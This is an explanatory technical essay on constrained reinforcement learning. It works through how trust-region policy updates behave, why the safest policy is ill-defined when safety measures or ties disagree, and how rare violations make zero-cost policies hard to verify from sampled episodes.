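# Why a safest policy is hard to identify in constrained reinforcement learning, and how update rules can move towards it

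## What does constrained reinforcement learning ask for, and how does an update change a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which tracks events the designer wants to prevent or ration, such as collisions, breaches of a speed limit or use of battery charge. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) motivates the approach with the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product. An arm completely free to experiment could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people nearby. A designer may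 find it easier to limit such events than to work out how much reward each one should subtract.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$; the next state then follows with probabilities that depend only on that state and that action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. One run of a policy from a start state produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. To add the rewards up, the designer picks a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value (at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37%). The expected reward of the policy is the average of this total over trajectories:

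$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a cost function $c$ and a cost limit $d$ as well. The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ has the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. Problems may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for what follows. The designer has some freedom in choosing what the cost measures. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention two common choices: an indicator that equals 1 in unsafe situations and 0 elsewhere, and a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary. They assume that costs are never negative, which matters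 later.

Linear programming finds an optimal policy directly for a small CMDP with known transition probabilities. This method does not work for a robot with dozens of sensor readings and an unknown environment. The robot's policy is typically a neural network with thousands of parameters, which training has to improve step by step from recorded trajectories.

### Soft and hard limits

Some costs only need to stay within a budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charging station. Using energy does no harm in itself, so a positive limit $d$ suits this case. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a paper about a training method for zero-cost limits, calls this a soft constraint. It contrasts it with the hard constraint on a robot that works among people, where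 a single collision counts as failure and $d$ is set to 0. The paper also assumes that training happens in simulation, where accidents hurt nobody, so only the finished policy has to be safe.

The distinction matters because $J_c$ is an average, and a positive limit on an average does little to restrain individual episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a problem of two actions. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. If the designer allows an expected damage of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn, and its damage averages 5. But one episode in six ends with no damage, and about a third of episodes ($(5/6)^6$, or 33%) end with 6 units or more. If the designer instead allows at most 5 units in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five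 times and then right. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this stricter demand as a separate problem, in which the total cost must stay below the threshold with probability one.

An optimal policy also tends to use all of a positive limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, then every optimal feasible policy has $J_c = d$ exactly. Their proof, for finite problems, uses the frequencies at which a policy visits each state-action pair, since reward and cost are both linear in them. If a feasible policy's cost is below the limit, mixing in a little of a reward-maximising policy raises the reward and keeps the cost within the limit, so the original policy was not optimal. A designer wants this when the cost is battery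 use, but when the cost counts collisions, it means that the optimal policy has as many collisions as the limit permits.

At $d = 0$ the gap between the average and the single episode closes. Let the cost be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t \text{ is unsafe}).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every probability in it is zero. In that case, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is also zero, because it is at most the undiscounted sum of these probabilities. Conversely, a policy with zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state has zero expected cost. The argument holds for costs of any size, as long as they are positive in unsafe states and zero elsewhere. It fails if costs can be negative, because negative costs in safe states could offset the cost of a collision. Wagner and colleagues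 use this equivalence to restate "never enter an unsafe state" as an ordinary CMDP, so they can use standard constrained optimisation methods.

This match holds only at zero. Suppose the designer tolerates a 5% chance that an episode contains any unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this kind of tolerance into a cost limit by subtracting a small allowance from the cost at every step. Without discounting, the limit then requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most 0.05. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the 5% requirement, since the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. But a policy can meet the 5% requirement and still break the cost limit. For example, a policy that enters unsafe states in one episode out of a hundred, and spends twenty steps in them when it does, has a 1% chance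 of failure but an expected 0.2 unsafe steps per episode.

Wagner and colleagues also object that positive limits in safety-critical work mix the statement of the problem with a setting that practitioners tune until training goes well. Benchmarks commonly use a positive limit, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The objection is strong for limits on collisions but very weak for limits on battery use.

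### The two-step example

A problem with two choices is enough to show most of what can go wrong in training. It is a simplified form of an example that Wagner and colleagues use. The agent starts in state $s_0$, next to a room. With probability $p$ it enters and earns a reward of 1; otherwise the episode ends with nothing. Inside the room it takes an unsafe action with probability $q$ and pays a cost of 1, or takes a safe action and pays nothing. With the discount factors dropped,

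$$J_r = p, \qquad J_c = pq.$$

The cost is zero whenever $p = 0$ or $q = 0$. The best zero-cost policy has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the agent always enters, never acts unsafely, and earns a reward of 1. Training starts from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, where the expected reward is 0.5 and the expected cost is 0.4.

The example contains no real trade-off between reward and safety, because the target policy earns the greatest possible reward and incurs no cost. Any difficulty comes from the route that training takes.

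### The policy gradient

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy. The reward gradient $g_r$ is the direction in parameter space in which $J_r$ rises fastest, and the cost gradient $g_c$ does the same for $J_c$. Nobody can compute either one exactly without a model of the environment, but trajectories from the current policy are enough to estimate them. The estimate rests on a quantity called the advantage. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under its current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the same expectation if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage $A_r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The policy gradient, in the notation of Fan and colleagues, is

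$$g_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[A_r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy produces, with later states discounted. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change of parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The formula thus makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, each in proportion. The cost gradient has the same form with the cost advantage $A_c$.

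An advantage is always relative to the current policy. In the two-step example, the expected cost after entering the room is 0.8, while the average over both choices at $s_0$ is 0.4, so entering has a cost advantage of $+0.4$ (for costs, a positive advantage is bad). Entering is harmless in itself. The advantage comes entirely from what the current policy does inside the room, and it would be zero if $q$ were zero.

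For a small step $v$ in the parameters, the two gradients give the changes in reward and cost as inner products:

$$J_r(\theta + v) - J_r(\theta) \approx \langle g_r, v\rangle, \qquad J_c(\theta + v) - J_c(\theta) \approx \langle g_c, v\rangle.$$

A step raises reward if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with $g_r$, and it lowers cost if it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with $g_c$. If $p$ and $q$ are themselves the parameters in the example, the derivatives of $p$ and $pq$ give $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (q, p) = (0.8, 0.5)$ at the starting point. Their inner product is 0.8, which is positive, so a step straight up the reward gradient also raises cost. Increasing $p$ by 0.01, for example, adds 0.01 to the reward and 0.008 to the cost. A step can also raise reward while lowering cost. The step $v = (0.01, -0.02)$ makes entering slightly more likely and the unsafe action slightly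 less likely. Its predicted change is $+0.01$ in reward and $0.008 - 0.010 = -0.002$ in cost. The exact new cost is $0.51 \times 0.78 = 0.3978$, a fall of 0.0022, which is slightly more than the linear prediction.

### The trust region

The gradient's prediction gets worse as the step gets longer, and the gradient doesn't show how long a step can be. A bad step has lasting effects in reinforcement learning because the resulting policy also collects the next batch of data. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with a surrogate objective, which evaluates the new policy's actions but keeps the old policy's state frequencies, for which samples already exist. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true objective. The paper also proves a bound on how much the two objectives can differ as the new policy moves away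 from the old one.

They measure that movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$ is the set of policies whose KL divergence from it, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits, is at most a small number $\delta$. *Stochastic Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2017) contrasts this measure with ordinary distance between parameters. For example, if a policy computes a probability from a parameter $x$ by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but moving $x$ from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which hardly alters the agent's behaviour.

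Published methods differ in the order of the two policies in the divergence. Schulman and colleagues put the current policy first, as do Wagner and colleagues, whereas Achiam and colleagues put the new one first. For short steps, the order doesn't change the leading term. But with the current policy first, the divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the current one sometimes takes. Under that convention, no update in the two-step example can set $q$ to exactly zero, so training can approach the best zero-cost policy but never reach it.

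The theoretical guarantee behind a trust region is loose, so the case for trust regions is mainly empirical. Achiam and colleagues show that one exact update cannot lower the expected reward by more than $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage of the new policy's actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about $1400\,\epsilon$, which is too large to rule out a big drop in reward. They prove a bound of the same form on how far an update can overshoot the cost limit.

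### The Fisher matrix and the natural gradient

To find the best step inside the trust region, practical methods simplify the problem twice. They replace the surrogate objective by its linear approximation $\langle g_r, v\rangle$, and they replace the KL divergence by a quadratic one. The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide, and since zero is its minimum, its slope there is zero too. The first term that remains is quadratic:

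$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\omega\,\omega^\top\big].$$

Here $\omega$ is short for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the same factor as in the policy gradient, and the matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly each direction in parameter space changes the agent's choices. Maximising $\langle g_r, v\rangle$ subject to $\frac{1}{2} v^\top F v \le \delta$ gives

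$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_r^\top F^{-1} g_r}}\; F^{-1} g_r.$$

The vector $F^{-1} g_r$ is the natural gradient, which Schulman and colleagues credit to Sham Kakade. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ lengthens the step in directions that barely affect behaviour and shortens it in directions that affect it strongly. If the constraint used plain distance between parameters instead, the solution would point along the ordinary gradient $g_r$.

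As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the conjugate gradient method avoids inverting $F$ directly for a large network by approximating $F^{-1} g_r$ using only products of $F$ with vectors. A line search then shortens the step if the actual divergence exceeds $\delta$. Controlling the step length matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk with $\delta = 0.01$, averaging five runs of each method. The older natural gradient method, which uses a fixed step-size setting, did well on the two easier problems in the comparison but produced no forward hopping or walking, even with the best setting they found. Their trust-region method solved all the tasks.

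In the two-step example, the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries $1/(p(1-p)) = 4$ for $p$ and $p/(q(1-q)) = 3.125$ for $q$, with zeros elsewhere. The second entry has an extra factor of $p$ because the agent reaches the room only in that fraction of episodes. (Here each state is weighted by its expected number of visits; dividing all the weights by a common factor would only rescale $\delta$.) The natural reward gradient is $(0.25, 0)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the step increases $p$ by 0.071, from 0.5 to 0.571, and leaves $q$ unchanged. The exact divergence of that step is 0.0101, slightly over the limit, so the line search would shorten it. If the full step were taken, reward would rise by 0.071 and expected cost would rise from 0.4 to 0.457.

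Achiam and colleagues add the cost limit to the same linear and quadratic problem as a condition on the step, $J_c(\pi_k) + \langle g_c, v\rangle \le d$. Under a hard constraint, no step from the example's starting point can meet this condition. To first order, the expected cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, g_c^\top F^{-1} g_c} \approx 0.069$ within the trust region, so a single update can lower it from 0.4 only to about 0.33. The policy needs many updates to get near the limit, and the designer has to choose what those updates do about reward in the meantime.

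## What does "safest policy" mean, and is there only one?

If some policy has zero expected cost, the safest policies are the zero-cost ones, which never enter an unsafe state. But many problems have no zero-cost policy. For example, a delivery robot in a crowded corridor may risk a collision whatever it does. In such problems, the designer has to choose a measure of safety before asking which policy is safest.

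### Measures that disagree

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists four aims that a safety limit can have: to keep the total cost within the limit in every episode, to keep it within the limit on average, to make a breach unlikely, or to bound the expected cost of breaches. When no policy can be perfectly safe, each aim suggests a quantity to minimise. In the same order, these are the cost of the worst possible episode, the expected cost, the probability of any breach, and the average cost of the worst episodes. The last is usually measured by the conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost over a chosen fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10%.

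Three policies are enough to separate these measures:

| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of a violation | Worst episode | Mean of worst 10% | Mean of worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% chance of a cost of 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B: 50% chance of a cost of 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 30% chance of a cost of 1.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Policy A has the lowest chance of a violation, but its expected cost is four times that of policy B. Policy C has the lowest expected cost, while B's worst episode has a lower cost than the worst episode of A or C. Judged by the tail average, B is safest if the average covers the worst tenth of episodes, and C is safest if it covers the worst half.

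The right measure depends on what the cost stands for. Policy A is the best choice if any breach ruins the project, as with a contaminated clean room, because the size of the breach then hardly matters, but it is the worst choice if the cost measures the severity of injuries. The probability of a violation does not change after the first violation in an episode, so a policy that minimises only this probability can go on colliding once it has collided. The worst case ignores probability. In a noisy environment where almost anything can happen, every policy may have the same worst episode.

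The discount factor $\gamma$ can also change which policy counts as safest. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to cause a violation at step 100 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, while a policy with a 40% risk of an immediate violation has an expected cost of 0.4. The policy that is certain to fail therefore counts as safer. At $\gamma = 0.995$, its discounted cost is 0.606 and the order reverses. A designer who chooses $\gamma$ to make learning stable may not notice that it also determines this ranking.

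Some measures also need a policy that takes past costs into account. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent that must stay within a positive limit in every episode has to know how much cost it has already incurred, so a policy based only on the current state is generally not optimal. They solve this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. Under a hard constraint, where the limit is zero, the agent doesn't need this extra information, because its accumulated cost is always zero if it has kept to the limit.

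### States from which the agent can stay safe

Another definition, from control theory, compares policies by the states from which they stay safe forever. A state can be safe now but lead to an unsafe one under every policy. For example, a car speeding towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but if it can no longer stop in time, no policy will prevent the crash.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) build their method, RESPO, on this distinction in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\phi^\pi(s)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ ever reaches an unsafe state. This probability is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of $\phi^\pi$ over the possible next states. The policy's feasible set is the set of states where $\phi^\pi(s) = 0$. This requirement is stricter than the earlier one for a feasible policy, which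 only has to meet the cost limit. On this view, a safest policy is one whose feasible set is as large as possible.

The definition is incomplete, because two policies with the same feasible set can behave very differently outside it. In a deterministic environment, $\phi^\pi(s)$ is either 0 or 1, and outside the largest feasible set it is 1 for every policy, so it can't distinguish a policy that collides once from one that collides at every step. Ganai and colleagues therefore define a safest policy as one that minimises $V_c^\pi(s)$, the expected discounted cost from state $s$, and they note that there may be more than one. A policy that minimises this cost from every state also has the largest feasible set, since $V_c^\pi(s)$ is zero exactly when $s$ is feasible under $\pi$.

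Let $\phi^*(s)$ be the violation probability under such a safest policy, and let $V_r^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward. The RESPO objective is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(1-\phi^*(s))\, V_r^\pi(s) \;-\; \phi^*(s)\, V_c^\pi(s)\big],$$

where the average runs over start states. In the deterministic case, the problem also requires $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ for every start state in the largest feasible set. Here each start state has only one active term. Inside the feasible set, the agent earns as much reward as it can without ever causing a violation. Outside it, reward drops out and the agent minimises its discounted cost.

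An earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), minimises the largest single violation outside the feasible set. Suppose an agent can either pass through one state with a cost of 3 and be safe afterwards, or stay where it is and incur a cost of 2 at every step forever. RCRL would prefer staying because the largest violation is smaller, even though the discounted cost of staying is 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Ganai and colleagues also object that the largest violation gives a weak training signal, because it doesn't change when the agent improves elsewhere in the trajectory. They tested this by combining their estimate of $\phi^*$ with RCRL's measure of safety. On four simulated robot tasks, this hybrid had much higher costs than RESPO.

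Minimising discounted cost does not always bring the agent back to safety either. Suppose that returning to the feasible set costs 10 at once, and that staying outside costs 1 per step. The discounted cost of staying is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so the least-cost policy returns only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9. Ganai and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic environments. They show that if some policy can reach its feasible set in finitely many steps, the optimal policy also reaches its feasible set for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the proof, the cost of returning is at most the largest possible cost over a fixed number of steps, whereas the cost of never returning grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The discount factor needed depends on the length of the route back and on the size and spacing of the violations,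 which the designer usually doesn't know.

In noisy environments, RESPO's objective is harder to interpret as a definition of safety, because reward can compensate for cost when $\phi^*(s)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that from some state the safest policy has a 10% chance of a cost of 1 and earns no reward, while another policy has a 10% chance of a cost of 5 and earns a reward of 1. Then $\phi^*(s) = 0.1$, and the objective is $-0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.01$ for the safest policy and $0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ for the other. Both policies meet the paper's constraint for noisy environments, which requires zero cost with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$, here 90%. The optimum can therefore be a policy with five times the lowest attainable expected cost.

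The value of $\phi^*$ can also depend on which safest policy is chosen. If one policy has a 10% chance of a cost of 10 and another has a certain cost of 1, their expected costs are equal, so either could count as the safest, but $\phi^*$ is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. This does not happen in deterministic environments, where all least-cost policies have the same feasible set.

The convergence theorem for RESPO states that, with probability one, its policy updates converge to a locally optimal policy for this objective. The theorem covers finite problems with a maximum episode length and bounded rewards and costs. It also makes three assumptions:

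- The learning rates shrink on four separate schedules. The estimates of reward and cost learn fastest, followed by the policy, then the estimate of $\phi^*$, and finally the multiplier, which is the adjustable weight on cost in the feasible part of the objective.
- At least one policy that the parameters can represent has zero cost from every start state where $\phi^* = 0$.
- The value estimates, the policy and the estimate of $\phi^*$ are differentiable in their parameters, and the gradients of the policy and the multiplier do not change too abruptly.

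The proof also assumes that the function approximators are expressive enough for the reward and cost estimates to become exact. The assumption about schedules affects performance in practice. When Ganai and colleagues made the estimate of $\phi^*$ learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower on two of the tasks, reward was poor in every case. They explain that a fast estimate tracks the current policy's chance of failure instead of the safest policy's, while a very slow one gives the multiplier time to grow so large that reward hardly counts. The estimate used in practice also includes a discount factor to make it converge, so it too gives less weight to distant violations.

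### Does the answer depend on where the agent starts?

Minimising expected cost has an advantage over setting a positive cost limit, because the designer can find a safest policy without knowing where episodes will begin. Minimising $J_c$ alone means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the reward is minus the cost. With finitely many states and actions, such a process always has a single policy that is optimal from every state.

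This is no longer true under a positive limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two rooms. An episode starts in the left room with probability $\rho$ and otherwise in the right room. In the left room, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. In the right room, every action gives a reward of 1. The paper states the constraint as a minimum on a utility, which is equivalent to a cost of 1 for moving from the left room, 0.5 for staying there and 0 for any action in the right room, with a limit of 0.5. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

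If the agent stays in the left room with probability $x$, its expected reward and cost are

$$J_r = 1 - \rho x, \qquad J_c = \rho\left(1 - \tfrac{x}{2}\right).$$

The best policy stays as rarely as the limit permits, which gives $x = (2\rho - 1)/\rho$ when $\rho$ is at least one half. The agent should stay a third of the time at $\rho = 0.6$, two thirds of the time at $\rho = 0.75$, and always at $\rho = 1$. The left room is the same in all three cases, but the best policy there depends on how often other episodes start in the right room, where they use none of the allowance and leave more of it for the left room. Ding and colleagues obtain the same kind of result with a discount factor of 1/4, where the unique best policy at $\rho = 7/9$ stays exactly half the time.

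By contrast, the least-cost policy in this example always stays in the left room, whatever the value of $\rho$, because 0.5 is less than 1. A hard constraint also prevents a policy from transferring allowance between start states, because a policy with $J_c = 0$ has zero expected cost from every start state with positive probability.

Dependence on the start distribution is awkward for someone using the robot. Under a positive limit, the risk to a passenger who boards in the left room depends on how many other journeys begin in the right room, even though the passenger has no interest in those journeys.

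### Ties among safest policies

The lowest expected cost is a single number, but many policies can reach it. In the two-step example, an agent that never enters the room ($p = 0$) is as safe as one that enters every time and never acts unsafely inside ($q = 0$). Their cost signals are identical, although the first earns no reward and the second earns 1.

Larger problems have many more ties. An agent that moves among ten harmless states, with four harmless actions in each, has $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies, all with zero cost. Randomised policies add infinitely many more. Most of these policies may be useless. Ganai and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, with a cost limit of 0 and found few violations but reward close to zero.

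The shape of the zero-cost set also matters for learning. If the agent flips a coin before each episode to decide whether to never enter or to enter and act safely, its expected cost is zero because both policies have zero cost. But averaging the parameters of the policies $(p, q) = (0, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.4)$, which has an expected cost of 0.2. In parameter space, the safest policies lie on two edges of a square that meet at $(0,0)$, and the straight line between two of them can pass through unsafe policies.

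As a result, a policy can be locally optimal and still earn no reward. At $(0, 0.8)$, every nearby policy with zero cost also has $p = 0$ and zero reward, so no small change improves the reward without breaking the hard constraint. This point is therefore a local optimum, which is all that RESPO's convergence theorem guarantees.

### Breaking ties by reward

The natural way to choose among the safest policies is to take the one with the most reward. Wagner and colleagues define the target of their training method as a policy with the highest reward among those that attain the least possible expected cost. Such a policy is called lexicographically optimal, because a dictionary similarly orders words by the second letter only when the first letters match. In the two-step example, the unique answer is $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. If zero-cost policies exist, this is the same as solving the problem with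 $d = 0$. If none exist, the hard-constrained problem has no solution, but the lexicographic one still does.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives a version of this rule from axioms about rational preference. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about choices between gambles. If preferences are complete (any two gambles are comparable) and transitive, and also satisfy independence and continuity, then they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. Independence means that if someone prefers gamble $X$ to gamble $Y$, mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference. Continuity means that if $X$ is better than $Y$ and $Y$ is better than $Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

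They then add an axiom called Safety First. Let $o^\dagger$ be an unsafe outcome, and let $X$ and $Y$ be any gambles over safe outcomes. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)X \;\prec\; Y.$$

In words, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every gamble that is certain to be safe. This violates continuity. If $X$ and $Y$ are safe and $X$ is better, continuity requires some mixture of $X$ and $o^\dagger$ to be exactly as good as $Y$, but any chance of $o^\dagger$ makes the mixture worse than $Y$. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity can be represented by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order, but his theorem does not determine how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers suffice if continuity still holds among safe outcomes. The first ranks gambles by their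 probability of safety, and the second ranks equally safe gambles by expected utility.

In one of their examples, an agent moves on a grid with a horizon of four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one start state, the safer route leads away from the high reward, so the best policy gives it up. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes for the reward.

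The axioms support a strict order that puts the probability of safety first and treats every unsafe outcome as equally bad, so a scratch counts as much as a fatal collision. This is not exactly the order that Wagner and colleagues use. The two orders rank policies the same way if a violation ends the episode and has a cost of 1, without discounting. When costs vary in size, the rankings can differ, as with A and C in the table.

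With a lexicographic objective, the best policy also need not depend on the start state, whereas it can under a positive cost limit. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite decision problem with a lexicographic objective has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, as long as all the discount factors are below 1. Informally, the agent can first discard every action that fails to minimise cost and then maximise reward among the remaining actions, which is again an ordinary decision problem. (The theorem does not directly cover their own safety-first model, in which the probability of safety is undiscounted.) They attribute the difference between lexicographic and constrained problems to the independence axiom. In the two-room example, moving right from the left room breaks the limit if every episode starts there, but becomes the best choice if half the episodes start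 in the right room.

A strict order can also rank hazards. Ganai and colleagues trained two simulated drones to pass through a tunnel. The first priority was to avoid the walls, and the second was to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. A softer requirement was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. The trained drones never touched the walls and stayed far enough apart almost all the time. They broke the communication requirement in the middle of the episode, when one had to wait for the other.

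A cautious designer might break ties by robustness instead of reward, preferring the policy that stays safest if something goes slightly wrong. If the agent always enters the room and the probability of the unsafe action rises from 0 to 0.01, the expected cost also rises to 0.01. If the agent never enters, the same change has no effect. Never entering also avoids any hazard inside the room that the cost signal may have missed. Reward is still the better default, because never moving is often among the safest policies, and a robot that never moves is useless. But the choice is much less obvious when a designer has good reason to doubt the cost signal.

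The more serious objection concerns what happens when the costs are not quite tied. Suppose that the safe action inside the room still causes an accident once in a million times. The expected cost becomes

$$J_c = p\,\big(q + 10^{-6}(1-q)\big),$$

which is zero only at $p = 0$. The lexicographically optimal policy now never enters the room, and its reward drops from 1 to 0. The drop would be just as complete if the reward were worth a billion, or if the accident rate were a million times smaller. People do not treat safety this way in ordinary life: they drive to work, although staying at home has a lower risk of a road accident. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only problems where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such problems may be less common in practice.

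One remedy is to allow slack, as an earlier algorithm by Wray and colleagues does. If the designer accepts any expected cost within 0.01 of the minimum, the agent in the example can always enter the room and earn its reward of 1. But this slack is still a positive cost limit, measured from the lowest attainable cost instead of from zero. The best policy can then depend on the start distribution again, and reducing cost further within the slack does not improve the objective. Strict priority is therefore easiest to defend when the designer has good reason to think a useful zero-cost policy exists, as in simulated tasks where a careful agent can avoid every obstacle.

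## Why is the safest policy hard to recognise from experience?

Even if a useful zero-cost policy exists, nobody can tell from a policy's parameters whether its cost is zero, so the training algorithm has to infer this from recorded episodes. As policies approach zero cost, their records become hard to tell apart because nearly all episodes contain no violation.

### Counting rare violations

Suppose that a policy runs for $n$ independent episodes without a violation, and let $u$ be its true chance of a violation per episode. A clean record of this length has probability $(1-u)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

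$$u_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact formula for small medical trials, and drug-safety specialists call its approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a trial without a given side effect does not show that the drug never causes it. Similarly, a hundred clean episodes are compatible with a violation rate of 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. It would take about three million clean episodes to rule out the one-in-a-million accident that keeps a lexicographically optimal agent out of the room.

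The rule holds only if the tester picks the policy before seeing its record. Training produces many candidates, and choosing the one with the cleanest record weakens the bound. A policy with a 1% violation rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 clean episodes. Among twenty such policies, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 63%. To keep the overall error at 5%, the tester must limit the error for each candidate to 0.25%, which raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

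Finding the safer of two policies takes even more data. For two violation rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ with average $\bar u$, a standard formula in *Statistical primer* gives the number of episodes per policy as

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar u(1-\bar u)} + 0.842\sqrt{u_1(1-u_1)+u_2(1-u_2)}\Big)^2}{(u_1-u_2)^2}.$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per policy, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The tester sees about 70 violations in total in both comparisons, so rarer violations require a longer test. Successive policies in training usually differ by much less than a factor of two, and telling 1% from 0.9% takes about 148,000 episodes per policy.

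### The fading cost gradient

Training methods follow an estimate of the cost gradient instead of running such a test after every update. This estimate also depends on how many violations the data contain.

The simplest estimate multiplies the total cost $C$ of an episode by a factor $S$, the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's actions with respect to one parameter. The average of $CS$ over episodes is the cost gradient for that parameter. Let $C$ be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so that $J_c$ is the violation rate. Only episodes with a violation contribute, which gives

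$$\mathbb{E}[CS] = J_c\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{violation}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(CS)^2] = J_c\,\mathbb{E}[S^2 \mid \text{violation}].$$

The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. Whenever the gradient is not zero, it follows that

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(CS)}{(\mathbb{E}[CS])^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1-J_c}{J_c}.$$

Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the left side by $n$, so getting the standard error down to 10% of the gradient takes at least $100(1-J_c)/J_c$ episodes. The two-step example starts at a violation rate of $J_c = 0.4$, where this minimum is 150 episodes. It rises to 9,900 at a violation rate of 1% and to about a million at 0.01%.

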